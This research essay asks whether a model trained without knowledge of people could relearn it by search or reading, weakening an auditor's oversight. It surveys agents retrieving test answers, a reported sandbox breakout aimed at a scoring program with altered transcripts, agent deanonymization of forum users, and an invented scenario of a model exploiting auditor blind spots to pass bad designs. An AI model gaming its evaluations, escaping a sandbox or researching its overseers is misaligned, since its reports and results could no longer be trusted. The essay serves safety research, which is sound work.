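The amount a model has to read about people varies widely between tasks. For the rail steel, it has to read almost nothing, because the specification already expresses passengers' needs as a required lifetime. An alarm for train drivers is harder, because its designer needs a number for its loudness but also has to know how many false alarms drivers will tolerate before they start ignoring it. That tolerance depends on the drivers' workload and past experience, so a number from one study could be badly wrong for another railway.

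The only relevant measurements are indirect. Wang and colleagues' study of agents that find test answers online included Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed instead of the general web. Valyu never opened a page containing both the question and the answer on 100 questions from a medical licensing exam, but it did so 78% of the time on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

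The curated sources kept out the exam questions only because those questions came from somewhere else. But a railway auditor's checks probably come from the same standards and accident reports that a designer must read. A developer could remove every blog and forum from the collection and still leave in most of what the auditor looks for, because the model needs that material to produce a safe design. Required exposure is therefore the hardest kind to prevent, even though it may involve the fewest pages.

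### Searching for particular people

Agents are good at finding out about individuals when asked. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real identities. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent with web search then identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to identify than most because they had never tried to hide.

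A smaller experiment is closer to a restricted model's situation, because many of the clues were technical. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues had their agent try to identify 33 who had described their past research. It seems to have identified nine, was probably wrong about two, and refused or gave no name for the other 22. Nobody could check the matches with certainty. Earlier work had matched project descriptions in the same interviews to published papers.

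A model that knew a lot about metallurgy and nothing about people might still narrow down who an anonymous reviewer is, taking only steps that make sense as engineering. Suppose a reviewer of its rail design mentions an unusual way of testing welds. The model looks up the method to improve the design and finds the one group that uses it. It now has a short list of names and can read everything those engineers have written about which faults worry them.

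Profiling someone takes more work than finding their name. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that giving a model all of a person's online activity and asking for a profile was ineffective. Its system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among several agents, which go through the activity in batches, infer personal attributes and resolve contradictions. This is mildly reassuring about incidental exposure, because a model may learn little from scattered facts about an auditor unless it works to combine them.

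In all of these experiments, researchers told the agents to find or describe people. The results show that agents can do this, but not how often an agent with an engineering task would try to.

### Finding material about a test

The evidence is better on what agents do unprompted when the subject is their own test. Researchers often test search agents on public tests, and copies of the questions and answers may be online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents with their normal settings and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, the dataset site. Wang and colleagues checked every page that Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent retrieved during six medical tests, and also looked at a few commercial agents.

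Others reviewed records of earlier evaluations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for shortcuts in agents' logs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the same with its own evaluations in late 2025. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that writes simulated environments, checked whether the system's research agent had found the solutions to its tasks.

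| Study | Agent and test | How often agents found answers |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Perplexity agents, expert-level questions | About 3.4% of questions |
| Han and colleagues | Perplexity agents, short factual questions | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Tongyi, an older medical test | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues | Tongyi, five other medical tests | 0.9% to 7.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini Deep Research, 100 medical questions | 60% |
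| Kapoor and colleagues | Several agents, web research tasks | 8 cases |
| CAISI | Several models, 40 security challenges | 4 cases |
| CAISI | Several models, 498 coding tasks | 2 cases |
| *Agent2World* | Its own research agent, 50 tasks | None |

The rates seem to depend heavily on how widely people have copied a test and on which search engine the agent uses. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. Less than a year later, when the researchers looked beyond Hugging Face, Google's agent was opening pages with both question and answer for most of its medical questions. *Agent2World* reports no cases in 50 tasks, but its check looked for identical runs of ten words or symbols and would miss a reworded solution. A true rate of 5% would also produce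 no cases in 50 tasks about 8% of the time.

Agents generally used the answers they found. One Perplexity agent noted in its reasoning that it had found the official answer, compared it with its own calculation, and chose the official one. On the older medical test, the Tongyi agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time when it retrieved a page with the solution, and 79% of the time one turn later. Finding only the question helped much less. Gemini Deep Research hardly benefited from web search, scoring 97% without it and 99% with it.

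In the Tongyi runs, on four of the five tests with enough data, an agent that had found the question online was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later turn as one that had not. This is probably partly because widely copied questions tend to appear with their answers. But it is also consistent with agents following leads from the pages they find, and a model that came across one page about its auditor might find others the same way.

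None of this requires an agent to suspect that it is being tested. If it searches for the words of a question, a page with the same words will rank highly. Similarly, a restricted model that searched for the details of its design brief could find an auditor's published review of a similar design without knowing what an auditor is. How much a model finds out about its operator may therefore depend a lot on what the operator has put online.

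CAISI found models looking for published solutions to their security challenges, and reported that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. In the most extreme case, in July 2026, models in a security test broke out of their sandbox and into other companies' systems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which ran the test, first said the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring program. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so this one event doesn't show how often such breaches happen. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, which is a problem for any developer who relies on logs to see what a model has read.

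Angulo and colleagues argue that the answers a system finds during a test depend on the particular run, so test designers can't rule them out in advance. They also don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the system obeys. Both points apply to restricted models. A developer who found little about people in last month's logs would have to check again after changing the task or the search engine, and telling the model to avoid pages about people wouldn't guarantee that it did.

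In these cases, agents found material about tests, but none looked up the people who wrote or graded them. An answer key is also far easier to use than a description of an auditor's habits. The cases are good evidence that agents come across operator information and act on it when its use is obvious, but they don't show how often an agent would research its judges.

### Knowing what to look for

All these agents had already learned a lot about people, and usually about tests too. An agent that looks for a published solution has learned that people set challenges and like to write about how they solved them. A restricted model might never try that query.

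*LiveBrowseComp* shows how much agents rely on what they already know. Its developers traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. More than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning, rising above 60% in later rounds. The developers then wrote 335 questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days, which the models could hardly have learned in training. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on a similar older test, although both tests took human searchers about the same effort.

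That drop probably understates the handicap of a restricted model. The new questions concerned films, sports matches and software flaws. The agents had already learned what those were and lacked only the latest facts. A model that had never learned why inspectors make mistakes would lack the idea that there was anything to search for, so its deliberate searches about people should be rarer and worse.

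The model's other queries would still come from what it had read. In the rail example, the accident report might cite a study of errors in night-shift inspections, and the model could search for the study's title because the report listed such errors as a cause of the broken rail. Knowing little about people would do little to keep the model from learning about them through leads like this, or through a specification it has to read. A developer could measure the difference between a restricted model and an ordinary one by giving both the same engineering tasks and search tool, then sorting every page about people in the logs by whether the model had asked for it, needed it or just come across it.

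## Whether a model ignorant of people can use what it reads about them

Suppose a restricted model reads in the report on the broken rail that an inspector at the end of a night shift mistook a crack for a surface mark. It could probably repeat this if asked. To predict what a different inspector will miss next month, it would also need some knowledge of how tiredness affects attention, which the report's writer assumed every reader has.

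No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model trained without knowledge of people can use what it reads about them. But researchers have given models text about other subjects they lacked knowledge of, including hazardous biology, a rare language and everything written after 1930. Others have studied how ordinary models learn to reason about people.

### Finding an answer on the page

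The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, for which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the biology that might help someone make a weapon. The models were otherwise identical, so any difference between them comes from the data. To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers tested the models with a public set of questions about related but harmless laboratory knowledge.

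Their filter had two stages. The first used the list of about 6,000 telltale terms described earlier and let through more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then picked out which of the rest to remove. It was meant to keep advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, and to remove instructions for making a pathogen. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training. The stricter version skipped the classifier, while the milder one used it only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

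Ignorance was hard to test because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on four-option questions, where guessing should score 25%. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge hardly changed. After 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of papers the filter had removed, they still scored below the unfiltered model.

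For the open-book test, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. Experts had to be able to answer the questions from memory, and non-experts had to find them hard without the abstracts but trivial with them. Each model answered the questions without the abstracts and then with them. The filtered models were close to chance without the abstracts. According to the researchers' *Deep Ignorance* blog post, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts. The researchers suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the text.

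An abstract in the context helped the filtered models more than hundreds of millions of tokens of training did, but the comparison favors reading because each abstract contained the answer to its question. The questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract available, since a model could answer them by finding the relevant sentence and matching it to an option. The blog post compares the test to perfect retrieval, with nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory in the results.

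The filtered models had also learned a lot that helped them understand what they read, such as ordinary biology, what a virus is and how a scientific abstract works. The result therefore applies best to a model that lacks only operator information, since it also has the background to understand a page that supplies what is missing. If a page stated that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, a STEM-only model might correctly answer a question about this but be unable to do anything else with the information.

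### Making the model fail at reading

One defence in *Deep Ignorance* did affect reading. When a network processes text, each of its layers produces activations, lists of numbers that represent what it is working on. Circuit breaking is a short period of extra training that scrambles these activations whenever a forbidden subject comes up. If $h(x)$ is the original model's activation on a text $x$ and $h'(x)$ is the activation after the extra training, the training aims for

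$$h'(x) \approx h(x) \ \text{ for harmless } x, \qquad h'(x)\cdot h(x) \approx 0 \ \text{ for forbidden } x$$

The second condition puts the new activation at right angles to the old one, so later layers can't use it as they used the old one. The researchers applied this at six layers, using one collection of papers on the forbidden subject and another of harmless text.

The filtered models with circuit breaking failed the biology questions even when their context included the abstract with the answer. Filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, and circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of what is in the context. This result is more relevant to a developer who wants the system guarantee.

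This protection is fragile, though. In models with circuit breaking alone, further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no biology papers, quickly restored the lost ability. A developer could accidentally do the same to a restricted model by training it on records of its engineering work. No defence the researchers tested withstood combined attacks.

Circuit breaking would also be hard to apply to people in general. The biology version seldom interferes with other work because few documents discuss the forbidden subject, but people appear in the accident reports and specifications that a transit designer has to read. A model that broke down whenever a driver appeared in the text would be useless. Applying circuit breaking only to text about auditors and testing would be more practical, but the model would have to react differently to an auditor and a driver. A restricted model may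 be as poor at this as Rathi and Radford's filtered models were at telling branches of medicine apart.

### One grammar book

Answering a question from an abstract takes a fact, but predicting what an auditor will do is closer to a skill. Some of the best evidence on whether a model can gain a skill by reading comes from work on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written text. *Machine Translation from One Book* gave language models a linguist's 500-page grammar of Kalamang and asked them to translate. They could do so to some extent, but not as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

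Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, wanted to know which part of the book had helped. They separated the example sentences and word pairs, which come with translations, from the explanations of how the grammar works. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one part, the other, or both. The scores measure overlap with a correct translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

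| What the model had to read | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the text and provided most or all of the benefit. Translation in one direction was slightly better with the whole book, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this, based on a statistical analysis, to the book containing more of the words in the test sentences. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that adding the explanations may even make translations worse.

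If learning about people is like learning Kalamang in this respect, a restricted model would learn more from an auditor's past decisions than from a textbook on how auditors think. A classifier that filters out psychology would then remove the textbook but let through the more useful source, a table of designs with a verdict beside each, because nothing in the table looks like psychology.

Newer models can do more with rules alone. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested models on pairs of languages invented for the study, which no model could have seen, and gave them the complete translation rules but no example translations. GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand entries a human language would need,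 and noticeably on sentences of more than 20 words. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, making one up and leaving a word untranslated.

A single rule about an auditor, such as "never checks ventilation on short tunnels", is like one of the small grammars, and a current model could presumably apply it without any examples. A general account of how people behave would be more like one of the large grammars. It would also be much less exact than Petty and colleagues' rules, which were complete and had no exceptions.

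Training can improve a model's ability to use a reference book. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a small Qwen model dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar, and rewarded it for good translations. On five languages unrelated to those in its training, its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations instead lowered the score to 0.09, although it gave better results on the languages the model had trained on. Rewarding good translations seems to have taught the model how to use the material, while fine-tuning taught it particular languages. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues tested twelve existing methods for helping models learn from their context on the invented laws and other new material in CL-bench, and found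 that these methods added little to simply giving the models the whole text.

Practice on engineering handbooks, like the AllSpark Team's training, might help a restricted model use texts about people. But the language experiments probably overstate how much it could learn from such texts. One Kalamang sentence in the grammar is about a dog that ate a fish. A model translating it has already learned what dogs, fish and eating are, so it only has to attach new words to familiar concepts. A model that has never learned about embarrassment lacks the concept that the word refers to.

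### A model from 1930 tries to program

Models trained only on old text come closer to lacking the ideas themselves. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. The model had no knowledge of digital computers. They gave it and smaller models of the same kind a few short Python programs as examples, then asked for new programs, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. For comparison, they tested modern models of the same design trained on the web, which includes a lot of code.

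The old-text models did far worse, though they were given the same examples. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model produced the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that the model understood inverse functions, which people had written about long before 1931. So the model could apply this old idea to new material, but a few examples didn't teach it to program.

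This is somewhat encouraging for a restricted model. Part of the gap may come from the quality of the old text. In a separate test, models trained on machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions that people had typed out, and 70% as efficiently after the scans were partly cleaned. The models here also saw only a few example programs, much less than an agent could find by searching. They had no programming textbook and couldn't run their programs to learn from the errors. They were also small by current standards, and larger ones did slowly but steadily better.

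Another model trained on old text, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, received more help. According to its model card, it was trained on text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then rewarded for explaining why the physics it knew could not account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on its developer's own physics test, and a later version did better. Because it had been trained in this kind of reasoning, the score is weak evidence of what it could have done by reading alone. Still, a developer might use similar training so that a restricted model revises its engineering theories when measurements contradict them, and the model could then respond the same way to surprising facts about its auditors.

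These projects also show how hard it is to make a model ignorant, even when the boundary is a date. The 1930 model had information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, probably from modern introductions to old books or from misdated documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The results generally matched the models' cutoff dates, but the test could not rule out leaks. If a model can already do something because of a leak, a researcher may wrongly attribute that ability to what the model has just read.

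### Where understanding of people comes from

Reading is more likely to replace missing training if the ability comes from a few kinds of text. Psychologists often test understanding of other minds with a false-belief task. In one version, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves the book to a basket while he is gone. A person who understands that John can be wrong expects him to look in the box. If John had watched the move, they would expect him to look in the basket.

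Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 passages of this kind to 41 open models. Each passage broke off just before the location, and they measured which of the two places each model gave the higher probability. In 14 of the models, or 34%, the prediction depended reliably on what John had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%, while the average model, at 56.4%, was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Most of the models were small and well behind the current leaders, so the scores don't indicate how well AI can now do this, but they suggest that predicting text can teach a model something about beliefs.

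*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed the same ability during training. In a model with 13 billion weights, tracking the situation, such as where the object is, generally improved before tracking beliefs. Both improved with more training text, and false-belief performance was strongest in large models trained on a great deal of it. A restricted model would presumably reach the first stage, since engineering text is full of objects that move. It might also get part of the way to the second. Technical manuals explain that a controller acts on its last sensor reading, so if the sensor fails before a valve closes, the controller continues to treat the valve as open. A model that understands this could handle the story about John as a problem of outdated data.

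That analogy covers where John will look, but not whether he will be too embarrassed to ask for help. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that models use some of the same internal machinery to reason about minds and to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If so, a developer may not be able to remove a model's ability to reason about minds without harming its ability to understand implied meaning. To be a good assistant, a model must recognize that an engineer who writes "this weld looks a bit optimistic" is asking for a stronger weld. A model that can do this has some of what it needs to understand text about people.

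Feedback after the main training may also contribute. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained to follow instructions outperformed children on such tasks, while models without that training did not. Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction training in their sample. Practice aimed directly at the skill has also had mixed results. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that rewarding small models for correct answers did not improve their ability on new kinds of task. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that the method works if the models reason before answering and the exercises can't be solved with a trick. All of these models had already read a vast amount about people. If even they need carefully designed practice to reason well about beliefs, a few web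 pages are unlikely to be enough for a model that knows nothing about people.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* proposes an experiment that would help more than any of these. It would vary the text in a model's main training to find out which kinds improve the model's reasoning about minds. If novels and conversations helped most, a developer could leave those out and keep the accident reports. If nearly all text contributed a little, no filter could remove the ability without removing most of the training data.

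### Precise knowledge and propensities

The *Deep Ignorance* researchers had to explain why filtering worked for biology when other teams had found it did not work well for toxic language. Two of those teams had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The other teams concluded that a model may need to know what harmful behaviour is in order to avoid it.

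The *Deep Ignorance* conference paper conjectures that this applies only to propensities, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. A model can be rude without knowing anything precise. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. The conjecture fits the paper's results and those of the other teams, but no experiment has tested it directly.

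Some knowledge of people depends on precise facts, and some doesn't. Operator information is precise and usually appears in a few documents, so filtering should remove it well. The findings of psychology are also precise, but they appear in many more documents. Like a propensity, the ability to predict what someone will do doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model could pick it up from almost any story, argument or email. It isn't a propensity, though, because a model can have the ability and never use it.

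The conjecture is about what filtering can remove, but the same distinction probably affects what reading can restore. A filter can remove a fact that appears in only a few documents by removing those documents, and a search can restore it by finding one of them. An ability that comes from millions of documents is very hard to filter out, and no single page can restore it. Operator information is therefore the easiest knowledge to exclude and also the easiest for a search tool to restore. A developer who somehow excluded the general understanding of people would have given up much more, but would probably keep more of the benefit of the exclusion.

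Manipulation depends partly on a model's tendencies. If the conjecture is right, removing psychology from the training data would do little to change a model's tendency to exploit an auditor's blind spots. It would remove some of the knowledge the model could use to do so, but a search tool might supply that knowledge again.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need two models of the same design, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without material about people. Each would answer the same questions closed-book and then open-book. The questions should test both whether a model has a fact and whether it can apply it, because a model may do the first and fail at the second. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which trains models to take account of their users, makes a similar distinction. It tests both working out what someone believes and using personal context to help them,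 on the grounds that a model can get the first right and still make mistakes with the second.

Suppose a model reads a text about anchoring and pressure from managers, including an experiment in which people who had seen a high price for a house valued it more highly. A factual question would be which way the valuations moved. A prediction question would describe an inspector who must judge whether a crack is serious, the day after a manager announced that the line would reopen, and the model would have to predict what the inspector is likely to write. The model could not copy this answer from the text, which would not mention inspectors or cracks.

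The useful number is how much of the gap between the models reading closes. If $F$ stands for the filtered model's score and $U$ for the unfiltered model's,

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{F_{\text{open}} - F_{\text{closed}}}{U_{\text{open}} - F_{\text{closed}}}$$

The share is 0% if the text doesn't help the filtered model and 100% if it brings that model level with an unfiltered one that has read the same text. The scores below are invented, for four-option questions on which guessing gives 25%:

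| Type of question | Filtered, closed-book | Filtered, open-book | Unfiltered, open-book | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 27 | 88 | 92 | 94% |
| Prediction | 25 | 45 | 80 | 36% |

Reading adds 61 of a possible 65 points on facts and 20 of a possible 55 on prediction. The search tool therefore removes almost all the protection for facts but less than half for prediction, so a developer who tested only one would misjudge the overall effect.

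*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the share for facts would be high. The Python experiment suggests that the share for skills would be low after a few examples. The Kalamang results suggest that the share would depend on what the model reads, so the test should compare explanations with worked examples, and a single page with a whole book. In a final version of the test, the model would have to find the text itself.

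The researchers would need the unfiltered model's closed-book score, even though the formula leaves it out. If that model also scored 27 on facts without the text, the filter would have made no measurable difference, and the questions would just be obscure. The researchers would also need a third model, trained with the same amount of text removed at random, because taking people out of the training data removes so much text that the filtered model might be worse at reading comprehension on every subject. A low share restored could then have nothing to do with people. Giving all three models an open-book test on an unfamiliar engineering subject would be another check.

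The test would have to be large. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the 36% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, assuming the errors in the three scores are independent. With 100, the margin would be more than 20 points, which would make the result nearly useless.

Restoring a small share of what training left out can still do a lot of damage. In the earlier audit, reading about the auditor raised the share of bad designs that passed from 10% to 60%, and the share of approved designs that were good fell from 50% to 14%. Suppose a restricted model gets 36% of that increase, so that 28% of its bad designs pass. The auditor then approves about 25 bad designs along with the 9 good ones, and only 26% of the approved designs are good, which is about two thirds of the full drop from 50% to 14%. Test scores may not translate into approvals this directly, but a developer shouldn't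 take 36% to mean that 64% of the protection is left.

### What a closed-book failure leaves open

Models that do equally badly without a text can get very different scores when they have it, because an open-book score also depends on how well a model can use what it reads. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models did poorly on closed-book questions with or without circuit breaking, but only the models without circuit breaking answered well once they had the abstracts.

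*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning for privacy and copyright. A company may have to remove a customer's records from a model's weights, but if the customer later pastes those records into a conversation, they will expect the model to use them. Peng and colleagues therefore count it as a fault if unlearning stops the model from doing so.

Researchers taught two small models facts about invented authors, removed some of the facts with six different unlearning methods, and then asked about the removed facts with the answers in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the text. On one model, the drop ranged from 15.5% to 100%. When the prompt explained how an author from Kuwait worked memories of home into French writing, the model repeated the syllable "den" after one method and answered only "patrie" after another.

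Most of the unlearning methods penalise the model for producing the unwanted facts, and the penalty also impaired its ability to read about them. Circuit breaking has a similar effect by design. This might please a developer who wants the system guarantee. A model that never learned the facts has no such penalty, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* read their abstracts without trouble, so data curation protects less here than a crude unlearning method.

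Peng and colleagues then fixed this fault by adding a term to the unlearning procedure that rewards the model for answering as the original model did whenever the facts are in the prompt. With the facts supplied, the average score over three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the other, where 1 is perfect. Without the facts, the scores changed by only two or three percentage points.

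These were facts about people, though invented ones, and the models already knew what authors and memories are. A developer of restricted models might well make the same repair, because customers want a model that can read their files. If the developer reported only closed-book results, the figures would look almost the same before and after the repair.
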